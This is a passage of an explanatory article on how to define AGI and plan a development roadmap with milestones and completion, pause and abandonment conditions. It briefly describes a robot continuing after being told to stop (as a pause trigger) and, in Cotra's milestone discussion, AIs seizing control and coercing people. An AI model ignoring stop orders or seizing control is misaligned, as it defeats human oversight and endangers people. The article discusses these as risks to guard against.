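# Defining the Capabilities AGI Needs and Planning a Roadmap with Stopping Conditions

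## What an AGI roadmap contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Researchers disagree about how much breadth is enough, so anyone trying to build one has to state a target. An AGI roadmap is a plan for getting from existing systems to that target. A complete roadmap lists the abilities the finished system needs, orders them, names results that outsiders can check along the way, and states the conditions under which the people in charge would stop.

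### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper is mainly about the arms race that molecular manufacturing might set off, and it treats AI as a second technology with much the same effect. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind.

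The phrase spread by another route. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on broadly capable AI. In a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which he dropped as too edgy because narrow AI is also real. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. According to both, Gubrud's paper played no part.

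Goertzel was never fully happy with the word "general". He points out that no real system is totally general and that each will be better at some kinds of problems than others. Planners therefore have to specify how much generality they are aiming for.

People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which does one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but its builders would have had to reprogram it substantially before it could do anything else. A general system would be able to learn a new task instead.

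### How the chip industry did it

In *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, a guide for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Garcia and Bray (1997) describe a technology roadmap as a document that sets out what a product must do, the performance targets it must reach, and the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them. They insist that planners start from a need. For example, a car that uses less fuel is a need, and lightweight composite materials are one possible way to meet it. A planner who starts with the composites may miss a better option. When uncertainty is high, they allow planners to pursue several paths at once.

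The standard success story is the semiconductor industry's. In November 1992 about 200 people from American companies, universities and government met in Irving, Texas, for three days and planned the next fifteen years of chip manufacturing. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how the group assessed the current state of the technology and then set down what each of the next five generations would require. A few rows give the flavour:

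| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Memory per DRAM chip | 16 Mb | 64 Mb | 256 Mb | 1 Gb | 4 Gb | 16 Gb |
| Wafer processing cost (dollars per cm²) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.50 |

Feature size is the width of the finest details a factory can print on a chip. The first column is the starting point, which the participants knew because factories were already producing chips at that size. Everyone also accepted the unit of measurement, so eleven working groups could split up the job. The planners could allot 35 percent of the cost target to lithography (the printing step) and 25 percent to multilevel metal and etching, and each group knew what the others needed from it.

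For the 1994 update, the organisers also based the plan on the assumption that Moore's Law, here a fourfold rise in complexity every three years, would hold for another fifteen years. Many experts doubted it, but the coordinating committee kept the assumption because nobody could agree on a rate of slowing to use instead.

An agreed unit also lets people check later how far off their forecasts were. The 1994 edition forecast that the industry would reach 0.13 micrometres in 2004. The roadmap later became international, and ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) gave 2004 as the earliest date for the 0.09-micrometre generation to begin its production ramp. The two editions may define the length slightly differently, but a rough comparison suggests the industry was ahead of the 1994 plan.

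Spencer and Seidel acknowledge that roadmaps have drawbacks. A roadmap is out of date as soon as it is finished, the semiconductor roadmap cost about 1 million dollars a year, and scientists in basic research doubt that their work is predictable enough to map.

### What AGI planners lack

AGI in 2009 looked much more like basic research than like chip manufacturing. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reports that researchers at the 2009 AGI Roadmap Workshop lacked a well-defined starting point and a target that everyone accepted, both of which the chip makers had when they began.

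The AGI roadmap lacked a starting point because approaches to AGI varied so much. The 1992 chip roadmap assumed one mainstream technology, silicon CMOS. According to Adams and colleagues, AGI had nearly as many architectures as researchers, and each assumed a different initial state. Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, add that participants found it hard to agree on a direction because they had come with solutions, in Garcia and Bray's terms, and each favoured the roadmap that suited their own system.

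Adams and colleagues thought it practically impossible to measure human intelligence comprehensively and in fine detail because it is so varied. They set a broad target instead and used human development, from birth to adulthood, as a substitute for a detailed scale. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI.

Partial success is also weaker evidence of progress in AI than in chipmaking, which may be the most awkward difference for a planner. A factory that can print at 0.35 micrometres has clearly moved toward 0.25. But Adams and colleagues quote a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that an AI architecture meeting some of the requirements may not be extendable to the rest without losing what it can already do. A team could therefore pass half its milestones with an architecture that cannot pass the others.

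### The parts of a plan, using a household robot

Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account of the 2009 workshop, describes a test in which a robot stands at the door of an unfamiliar home and must explain itself, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. The author argues that the only economical way to pass is to build a machine that can learn any similar chore. If the goal were only to make coffee, a manufacturer could far more cheaply build a coffeemaker into the robot.

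Suppose a group decides to build that machine: a robot that learns new chores in homes it has never seen. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

A *capability* is something the robot can do across many tasks, described without specifying the method. Recognising objects in a cluttered room is a capability, while running a neural network trained on ten million photographs is a method and making coffee is a task. Burnell and colleagues describe their ten cognitive faculties (perception, memory, reasoning and so on) this way so that their framework doesn't require a particular design. When a plan's targets are capabilities, the team can drop a method that disappoints without changing the target.

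The *capability set* lists everything the robot must be able to do before the team may call it finished. This might be recognising objects, handling them, understanding speech, remembering, planning, and learning from a demonstration. The list also determines what the robot doesn't need, such as the ability to prove theorems. A plan for AGI needs a much longer list, so the finished robot would not be AGI.

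A *functional map* is a diagram that links those capabilities to the functions or components that produce them and shows which depend on which. To learn a chore by watching, the robot needs vision good enough to follow the householder's hands and a memory that keeps the sequence until the next day. To pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, it needs vision and movement to correct each other continuously. The map shows the team that work on speech can go ahead separately, while learning from demonstration has to wait for vision and memory. Making such a map is ordinary engineering for a robot, but a map for general intelligence is much less certain because, according to the Foresight Institute account, nobody really knew which pieces of intelligence are essential.

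A *milestone* is a result, stated in advance, that someone can check and that marks progress toward the target. An example is "In 20 homes picked by an outside tester, the robot makes acceptable coffee in at least 16 after one demonstration." "The robot is getting better at chores" meets none of these conditions. Whether 16 is a good score depends on the *human baseline*, which is how a stated group of people perform on the same task under the same conditions. If adults who have seen one demonstration succeed in 17 homes, a robot that scores 16 is close to the baseline. Scoring each capability separately against such a baseline gives a *cognitive profile*. A profile of today's robot would provide a measured starting point, which the 2009 workshop did not have.

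The team also has to decide which aids the robot may use. For a language model, these aids are the *harness*, the software around the model, such as tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues compare it to giving a person a calculator, which raises the score but means it is no longer obvious whether the score reflects the person's ability or the calculator's. A built-in database of every coffeemaker on the market would raise the same doubt about the robot's score.

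### Completion, pause and abandonment

A *stopping condition* is a rule, written in advance, that says what finding ends or suspends development and who acts on it. The robot plan needs three:

- A *completion condition* applies when the robot has reached the target. An outside tester draws 30 chores from a sealed list, and the project is finished if the robot learns as many of them as the adults do.
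- A *pause condition* applies when a danger has appeared or safeguards are missing. If the robot carries on after someone tells it to stop, the safety officer halts all home trials until the fault is found and fixed.
- An *abandonment condition* applies when an approach is not working. If a year of further training on demonstrations has not improved the robot's score on unseen chores, the funders end that approach. They may still pay for another.

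Medicine has long experience with stopping rules. *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* (Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues, 2016) discusses ending a clinical trial because the treatment works, because it does harm, or because continuing is futile. These reasons correspond closely to completion, pause and abandonment in an AGI roadmap. Tyson and colleagues consider it prudent to require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, but warn that an early false alarm can deprive future patients of a good treatment. Requiring less evidence to pause than to declare success also seems right for AI, because a pause is usually easier to undo than an accident, and a premature claim of success does more harm than a late one.

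To judge whether a trial has become futile, statisticians can calculate the chance that it will still reach a significant result if it runs to its planned size. They can recommend stopping when that chance falls below a threshold, often 10 to 15 percent. An AI project has no planned size in that sense, so its planners have to choose a cruder sign of failure, such as the flat year in the robot plan.

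In a trial of an electric-field treatment for brain tumours, the monitoring committee used its own judgment to recommend stopping, but a written stopping rule gave others a way to check that judgment. According to *Dose-enhanced versus standard TTFields for first recurrence of glioblastoma*, the protocol defined futility as fewer survivors at twelve months in the group receiving the enhanced treatment. Recruitment was slow, so the committee asked for an early look at the data. It found a 6 percent survival difference in favour of the enhanced treatment, well short of statistical significance, and calculated that confirming it would take another 250 patients. The committee recommended ending the trial for that reason. The written criterion was not met until the scheduled analysis six months later.

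In *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, Walter, Han and colleagues (2020) examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility and found that 58 percent had not formally specified any criterion for stopping beforehand. They still judged most of the decisions reasonable where they could check them, so the harm was mainly that outsiders often could not tell why a trial had ended.

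A roadmap can also easily omit who decides whether to stop. The current guideline for clinical trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks investigators to state who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies this idea to AI by proposing checkpoints during the development of a single model, for instance before its developers use it inside the organisation. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to argue to the project's board that continuing is safe.

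A pause condition can also fail because it takes effect too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's rule for halting development only after a model has passed the critical capability threshold, when the dangerous model already exists.

### Who writes these plans, and why

Research communities mostly want to divide the work and compare results. Adams and colleagues thought the lack of a common framework for this was the greatest obstacle to AGI research, ahead of the technical problems. Gruetzemacher and Paradice add that a roadmap could reveal dead ends and help newcomers enter the field. They doubt that a single path will be enough, and propose a network of possible paths with technologies on one layer and milestones on another.

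Individual research groups write plans around their own designs. Gruetzemacher and Paradice treat frameworks such as OpenCog and NARS as roadmaps of this kind, each laying out its developers' view of the path to AGI. Such a plan is useful for deciding what to build next, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a rival design would reach AGI sooner.

Companies need to know how good their systems are, and they need others to believe their claims. Burnell and colleagues complain that, without a sound measure, people both underestimate and overhype today's tools, which hurts policymakers as well as researchers. Because a company that builds these systems has an obvious stake in how they are measured, Burnell and colleagues, to their credit, ask for an independent third party to audit both the tests and the results.

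Governments use roadmaps to decide what to fund. Spencer and Seidel say the American government used the semiconductor roadmap this way. A state that ran its own AGI project would also have reasons to stop that its engineers could not see. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives the example of a diplomatic crisis with a rival alarmed by American progress, which the project's leaders would probably hear about before the technical teams did.

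Other people want milestones to serve as warnings, which was also the main purpose of Gubrud's paper. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers named results that would considerably change their view of whether AI could take over AI research. Coding came up most often as a near-term sign, and one researcher wanted to see a system write 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct. A regulator might reasonably treat that result as a cue to step in, even though an engineering team would celebrate it.

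The targets differ along with the purposes. FutureHouse, a nonprofit founded in 2023, is aiming for an "AI Scientist" that generates hypotheses and directs experiments, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That report uses AGI to mean human-level capability in general, and a system could meet FutureHouse's target while falling well short of AGI in this sense.

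## Choosing what will count as AGI

A team can't list the capabilities it needs until it has chosen what will count as AGI, and that choice also changes how far away AGI seems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. The median date for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. A planner who says only "AGI" could mean either milestone. Some of the gap between the dates may come from how the survey worded its questions, since wording alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

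### Paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, proposed an "employment test" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*) to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress. Nilsson meant this literally, and his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* shows a sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these, and his answer was "After all, humans do all of those things."

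Nilsson wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the jobs, and he ruled out passing with 1,500 specialised machines. Adams and colleagues adopted that passage as the practical goal of their roadmap. Meeting his target therefore requires hands, mobility and the ability to learn from a teacher.

OpenAI's 2018 charter also uses work as the standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard of performance than Nilsson's, which only required machines to do a job acceptably. But "most" lets the builders leave some work out, and the charter doesn't say whether manual work counts. In the position paper *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind infer that it probably doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. METR,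 an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids the question in its short overview *AGI* by limiting its definition to non-physical work. It requires a system to automate the vast majority of such work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

A target based on paid work can leave out abilities that nobody pays for directly. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, though they concede that both may contribute indirectly to the value of a film or the success of a manager. They also warn against requiring that machines have already replaced workers, and would ask instead whether the system *could* do the work. If actual replacement were required, a licensing law could delay AGI by ten years even if the machine were the same.

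Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on its cost. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that "human-level" can mean matching a person's work at any price or matching it for no more than the person would charge. A system that writes a good legal brief for a million dollars meets only the first standard.

METR also lists definitions based only on economic results, such as $100 billion in profit or 10 percent growth in the world economy. These are easy to check but nearly useless for writing a capability list, since a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product.

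### The full range of human cognition

Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and Google DeepMind still uses a similar idea. Burnell and colleagues want an AGI system to match the important aspects of human cognition, and they say existing tests don't cover its full breadth or reliably compare machines with people. This target includes abilities with no obvious market price but usually excludes physical ones.

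Definitions of AGI at first included physical abilities. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that common definitions dropped them once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This narrowing was convenient because it left out what machines did worst. Morris and colleagues defend leaving out physical skill, arguing that it makes a system more general but shouldn't be a requirement. They add that if some kinds of understanding turn out to need a body, builders will have to supply one anyway.

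The harder problem is that "what people can do" doesn't specify which people or which tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from having resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to" a human's to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The ten-part capability lists of 2025 and 2026 are attempts to specify at least the tasks.

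### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills within a given scope of tasks, after allowing for its priors, its experience and the "generalization difficulty" it faces. He thinks counting skills measures the wrong thing.

The scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, such as knowledge its designers built in, and experience is what it learns from. Generalization difficulty is roughly how much the new situations differ from those the system has already met. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game. One came with a library of openings and practised on ten million games, while the other came with almost nothing and needed only fifty games.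 They would score equally on a test of skill, but the second is well ahead under Chollet's definition. His reason is that a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that can't cope with anything else.

Chollet wants to compare general AI with humans, with both starting from similar knowledge. He therefore puts learning at the top of the capability list and leaves out most specific skills, which he regards as the output of intelligence.

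*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. A child may learn faster than an adult and still be unable to run an office. A planner who needs a system to run an office will care about its skill at the job as well as how efficiently it learned.

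### Reward across all computable environments

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure with no human comparison in it at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

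- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent. It is any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action, or gives a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ (mu) is an environment, meaning a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A maze, a card game and a job can all be environments.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
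- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
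- $\sum$ means that one multiplies each environment's weight by the agent's reward there and adds up the results. The total, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence and lies between 0 and 1.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments has two actions, "up" and "down", and rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. Deep Blue fails in simple environments like this one, and its skill at chess adds very little to its score because chess takes a much longer program to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that, on their measure, a crude learner that keeps statistics on the last two rounds is more intelligent than Deep Blue.

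They weight simple environments more heavily because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, yet 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. For a planner, a more practical objection is that the weights depend on how short a task's description is, regardless of whether anyone wants the task done.

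Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires proving that a program is the shortest one that describes the environment. This is impossible in general, because no general method can tell which of the shorter candidates will eventually finish running. The score also sums over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments instead, although Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

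Even with an exact score, a team would not know whether its machine had reached human level, because the formula includes no human baseline and nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Changing the reference machine can also change how agents compare. A machine could also match a person's total score by doing better at thousands of tiny puzzles and worse at everything people do for a living.

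Legg and Hutter also deliberately left a list of capabilities out of their measure. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and leave open which capacities produce it.

### Several finish lines

*Levels of AGI* classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard, and is classed as either narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

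| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | Rival definitions that Morris and colleagues place here |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who say language models already are AGI |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg; Shanahan; Suleyman |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | None |
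| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the upper thresholds. The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, so Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English essays with those of adults fluent in English. The Go program AlphaGo is Level 4 in the narrow column. As of September 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so it was an "Emerging AGI" overall.

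Morris and colleagues wanted several levels so that people could attach separate tests, risks and rules to each one, as they can with the car industry's levels of driving automation. The grid also separates disputes about what a machine can do from disputes about what "AGI" means. If one person says that AGI arrived in 2023 and another says that it still hasn't, they may agree entirely about what ChatGPT could do, with the first using the standard of Level 1 and the second that of Level 4.

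Generality is the weaker of the grid's two dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating it as a choice between two columns and propose five grades based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. Scientific American adds that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to make the comparison with humans. "Most tasks" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent, and a team would plan very differently for each.

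### Targets proposed instead of AGI

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, tries to avoid the term "AGI" because she thinks it is easy to water down. In an early 2026 post in her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, she proposes a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a clearer milestone. Such a population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

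This target requires far more capabilities than OpenAI's does. The AIs would have to run robots that repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres, and discover new science as materials ran short. The robots would also have to be deployed already. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains soon after the technology allows it. She thinks such a population of AIs might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

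Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she acknowledges that AIs might seize control earlier and coerce people into doing the physical work, so a government that waited for self-sufficiency could act much too late.

Mustafa Suleyman's "Artificial Capable Intelligence" is a more modest standard, which an AI would meet by turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Anyone can check the result, but Morris and colleagues worry that testing only for profit could encourage dangerous behaviour. Others prefer "transformative AI", which METR describes as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. That standard is easier to apply in hindsight than while a system is being developed.

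### One system under every target

Imagine a text-based system that does 95 percent of desk tasks as well as the median skilled worker. It has no body. It can use what it reads during a session but retains nothing it learns after training ends.

| Target | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Fails | At least ten of the 22 jobs in his sample require someone to be physically there |
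| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | It depends on whether manual work counts and whether the system beats people or only equals them |
| Full range of human cognition | Fails | It cannot see, hear or learn anything lasting |
| Chollet's definition | Unknown | The 95 percent says nothing about how efficiently it learns |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | No verdict | It has a score, but the scale has no human-level mark |
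| Levels of AGI | Probably "Competent AGI" | It reaches the median on most non-physical tasks |
| Self-sufficient population | Fails | The power stations would stop |

The Levels of AGI verdict is the most debatable, because Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. However, they classify the 2023 ChatGPT as general, and its underlying model didn't keep learning from conversations either, so they seem to accept learning within a session. If they required the learning to last, the system would not count as general at any level, however many desk tasks it could do.

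A robot body would help most with the employment test and self-sufficiency. It would make no difference to the Levels verdict or to Legg and Hutter's formula, which treats all contact with the world as an exchange of symbols. Lasting memory would matter under almost every definition. Nilsson's educable system needs it to learn a trade, and METR's system needs it, or a good substitute, to finish a project that takes months. The obvious substitute is a harness that saves written notes between sessions. A plan should specify whether such notes count as memory, because otherwise two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts about the same machine.

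A system could also do 95 percent of tasks without being able to do a single job unaided, for example if every job consists of 20 tasks and the system fails at one in each.

Real claims give a similar result. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition tested, the claim passed only under the one based on task performance. It failed under Levels of AGI and the definitions based on skill acquisition and psychological testing. It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored the claim alone, so other people might score it differently under some of them.

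### Whether general intelligence exists

Some psychologists think all these targets rest on a mistake. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American. She calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" and argues that different problems need different abilities, which can get in each other's way. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing quickly, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. She expects machines to face similar trade-offs.

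The dispute is older than AI. Charles Spearman proposed a single factor of general intelligence, *g*, in 1904, and it is well established that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. But as Adams and colleagues note, the same person can be far better in one domain than another, which helped motivate theories such as Howard Gardner's eight separate intelligences. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan also disputes *g*, arguing that intelligence tests capture what a culture currently values. Today's schoolchildren can program and do calculus, which almost nobody could a few hundred years ago, but he doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than their ancestors.

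*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, answers yes. It calls the view that general intelligence doesn't exist coherent, but sets it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI, without rebutting it. Its better argument, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises, is that people can recognise clear cases without knowing the exact boundary. Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it calculates better than anyone. This seems right, but it doesn't help a planner much, because a system under development will spend years between those two cases.

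A planner can avoid most of the objection by not relying on a general faculty. The employment test requires a machine to do many jobs, regardless of how many abilities it uses to do them. Legg and Hutter's measure likewise doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent. Gopnik's point is still a strong reason not to use a single average as the target, since a very high score in mathematics could hide an inability to plan. Scoring each capability separately avoids that problem.

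Her trade-offs are a bigger problem for the engineering. A machine might avoid them by using separate components for fast learning and long-term planning, which a child's brain can't easily do. But Laird and Wray's warning about extending a partial design still applies.

### Matching the target to the purpose

The full range of human cognition is the best starting point for a group that intends to build AGI. It is the only one of the four main targets that breaks down naturally into a list of capabilities, and it includes abilities that matter even though no one pays for them. The group should also add efficient learning, Chollet's concern, as a separate requirement, because a system without it will fail at anything the list omits.

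A labour ministry would do better with a definition based on paid work, particularly Nilsson's. The ministry needs to know about roofers as well as programmers, and it can spend years tracking the fraction of jobs machines can do before anyone claims AGI. Levels are more useful to regulators, who may want different rules well before AI reaches the top of the scale. People worried about AI takeover can use self-sufficiency to examine what an AI would still need humans for, provided they also watch for dangers that arise before it is self-sufficient. Legg and Hutter's formula suits theoretical work, where researchers can use it to compare simple agents without first agreeing on a human standard.

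The wording of any target has to settle the questions on which the verdicts above differed. A usable version might read: "The system performs at or above the median of skilled adults on 90 percent of a published list of non-physical tasks, at no more than the cost of their wages. It can learn a task that is not on the list from the instructions a new employee would get, and can still do it a month later without retraining." An outside tester would know from this what to test, although the numbers are invented and people could reasonably choose others.

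## Drawing up the list of capabilities

A team that adopts "the full range of human cognition" as its target still has to work out what that range includes. Researchers have derived lists from the demands of an agent's environment, discussion among experts, statistics on human test scores, and experiments on how the mind works. All the lists include memory, reasoning and learning. They differ on movement, motivation, self-knowledge, social skill and speed, often because the researchers used different methods.

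### Requirements from the agent's world

Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, start with the situations an agent has to cope with. They describe eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, and from these they derive twelve requirements for a *cognitive architecture*, the machinery of memory, learning and decision-making that an agent brings to every task. Adams and colleagues adopted both lists with small changes. In their 2012 version, the characteristics are:

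- The environment is complex, with varied objects that interact and have internal structure.
- The environment is dynamic and open.
- Patterns that matter to the task occur on several time scales.
- Other agents affect how well the agent does.
- Tasks can be complex, varied and new.
- Interactions between the agent, its environment and its tasks are complex and limited.
- The agent has limited computing power.
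- The agent's existence is long-term and continual.

The architecture must then:

- take on new tasks without reprogramming
- contain a symbol system, meaning internal symbols that it can combine and manipulate
- use knowledge specific to each sense
- use large bodies of diverse knowledge
- use knowledge at different levels of generality
- use "diverse levels of knowledge"
- hold beliefs that don't depend on what it currently perceives
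- use rich, hierarchical knowledge to control its own behaviour
- use knowledge about its own thinking, or *metacognitive* knowledge
- deliberate briefly or at length
- learn in diverse and comprehensive ways
- learn incrementally, while it is working

For example, some of the capabilities the household robot needs can be derived from the conditions it will work in. A pan can boil over while the robot is thinking, so it must be able to cut its deliberation short. The householder may put the milk away, so the robot needs a belief about where the milk is when it's out of sight. The robot will work in the same home for years, so it has to learn on the job.

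Adams and colleagues made three changes. They required objects to have internal structure that the agent can represent only in a complex and flexible way. They required the environment to be open, so that an agent can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Laird and Wray had asked for a "fixed structure for all tasks", but Adams and colleagues allowed the structure to change, even dramatically, as long as the agent makes the change and not its programmer.

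Deriving requirements this way forces a planner to give a reason for each one, but it is less helpful for describing the finished system. The twelve requirements do not include speech or movement, presumably because Laird and Wray expected an agent with the right architecture to acquire such skills.

### Fourteen areas from a workshop

The 2009 workshop also produced a list of things a human-level system should be able to do. Adams and colleagues arranged it in 14 areas, each with a few examples:

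| Area | Examples | Area | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The five senses, body position | Actuation | Physical skills, tool use, navigation |
| Memory | Working, episodic, procedural | Reasoning | Deduction, induction, cause and effect |
| Attention | Visual, auditory, social | Communication | Speech, gesture, pictures, music |
| Social interaction | Cooperation, competition | Emotion | Expressing, controlling, understanding it |
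| Planning | Tactical, strategic, social | Learning | Imitation, experiment, dialogue |
| Motivation | Creating subgoals, deferring gratification | Modelling self and others | Self-awareness, theory of mind |
| Building and creation | Objects, new concepts, social groups | Quantitative skill | Counting, simple measurement |

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. *Episodic memory* is memory for particular events, and *procedural memory* is memory for how to do things.

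The participants drew on their own judgment, and Adams and colleagues call the result an intuitive aid to thinking up tasks, not a rigorous method. They didn't believe cognitive science could yet supply a complete list. They wanted a broad list because a team that starts with a test environment tends to write only the tasks that environment makes easy. For example, a team with a virtual world full of corridors will test navigation and may never notice that its system can't use a tool.

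An informal list like this is easy to extend, but its categories overlap. Sympathy and empathy each appear under two headings, and communication is both a separate area and a part of social interaction. The quantitative entries stop at arithmetic with small numbers and measuring with simple tools. These skills would suit a robot in preschool, one of the workshop's proposed test settings, but an adult with only these quantitative skills would struggle in most offices.

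### How test scores yield a list

Psychologists who study test scores give many people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together, so they rely less on what a group of experts happens to think of. In an invented example, a thousand adults take four tests. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

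| | Vocabulary | History facts | Mental rotation | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| History facts | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mental rotation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Paper folding | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

*Factor analysis* is a search for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce this pattern. In the simplest model, a person's score on test $i$ is

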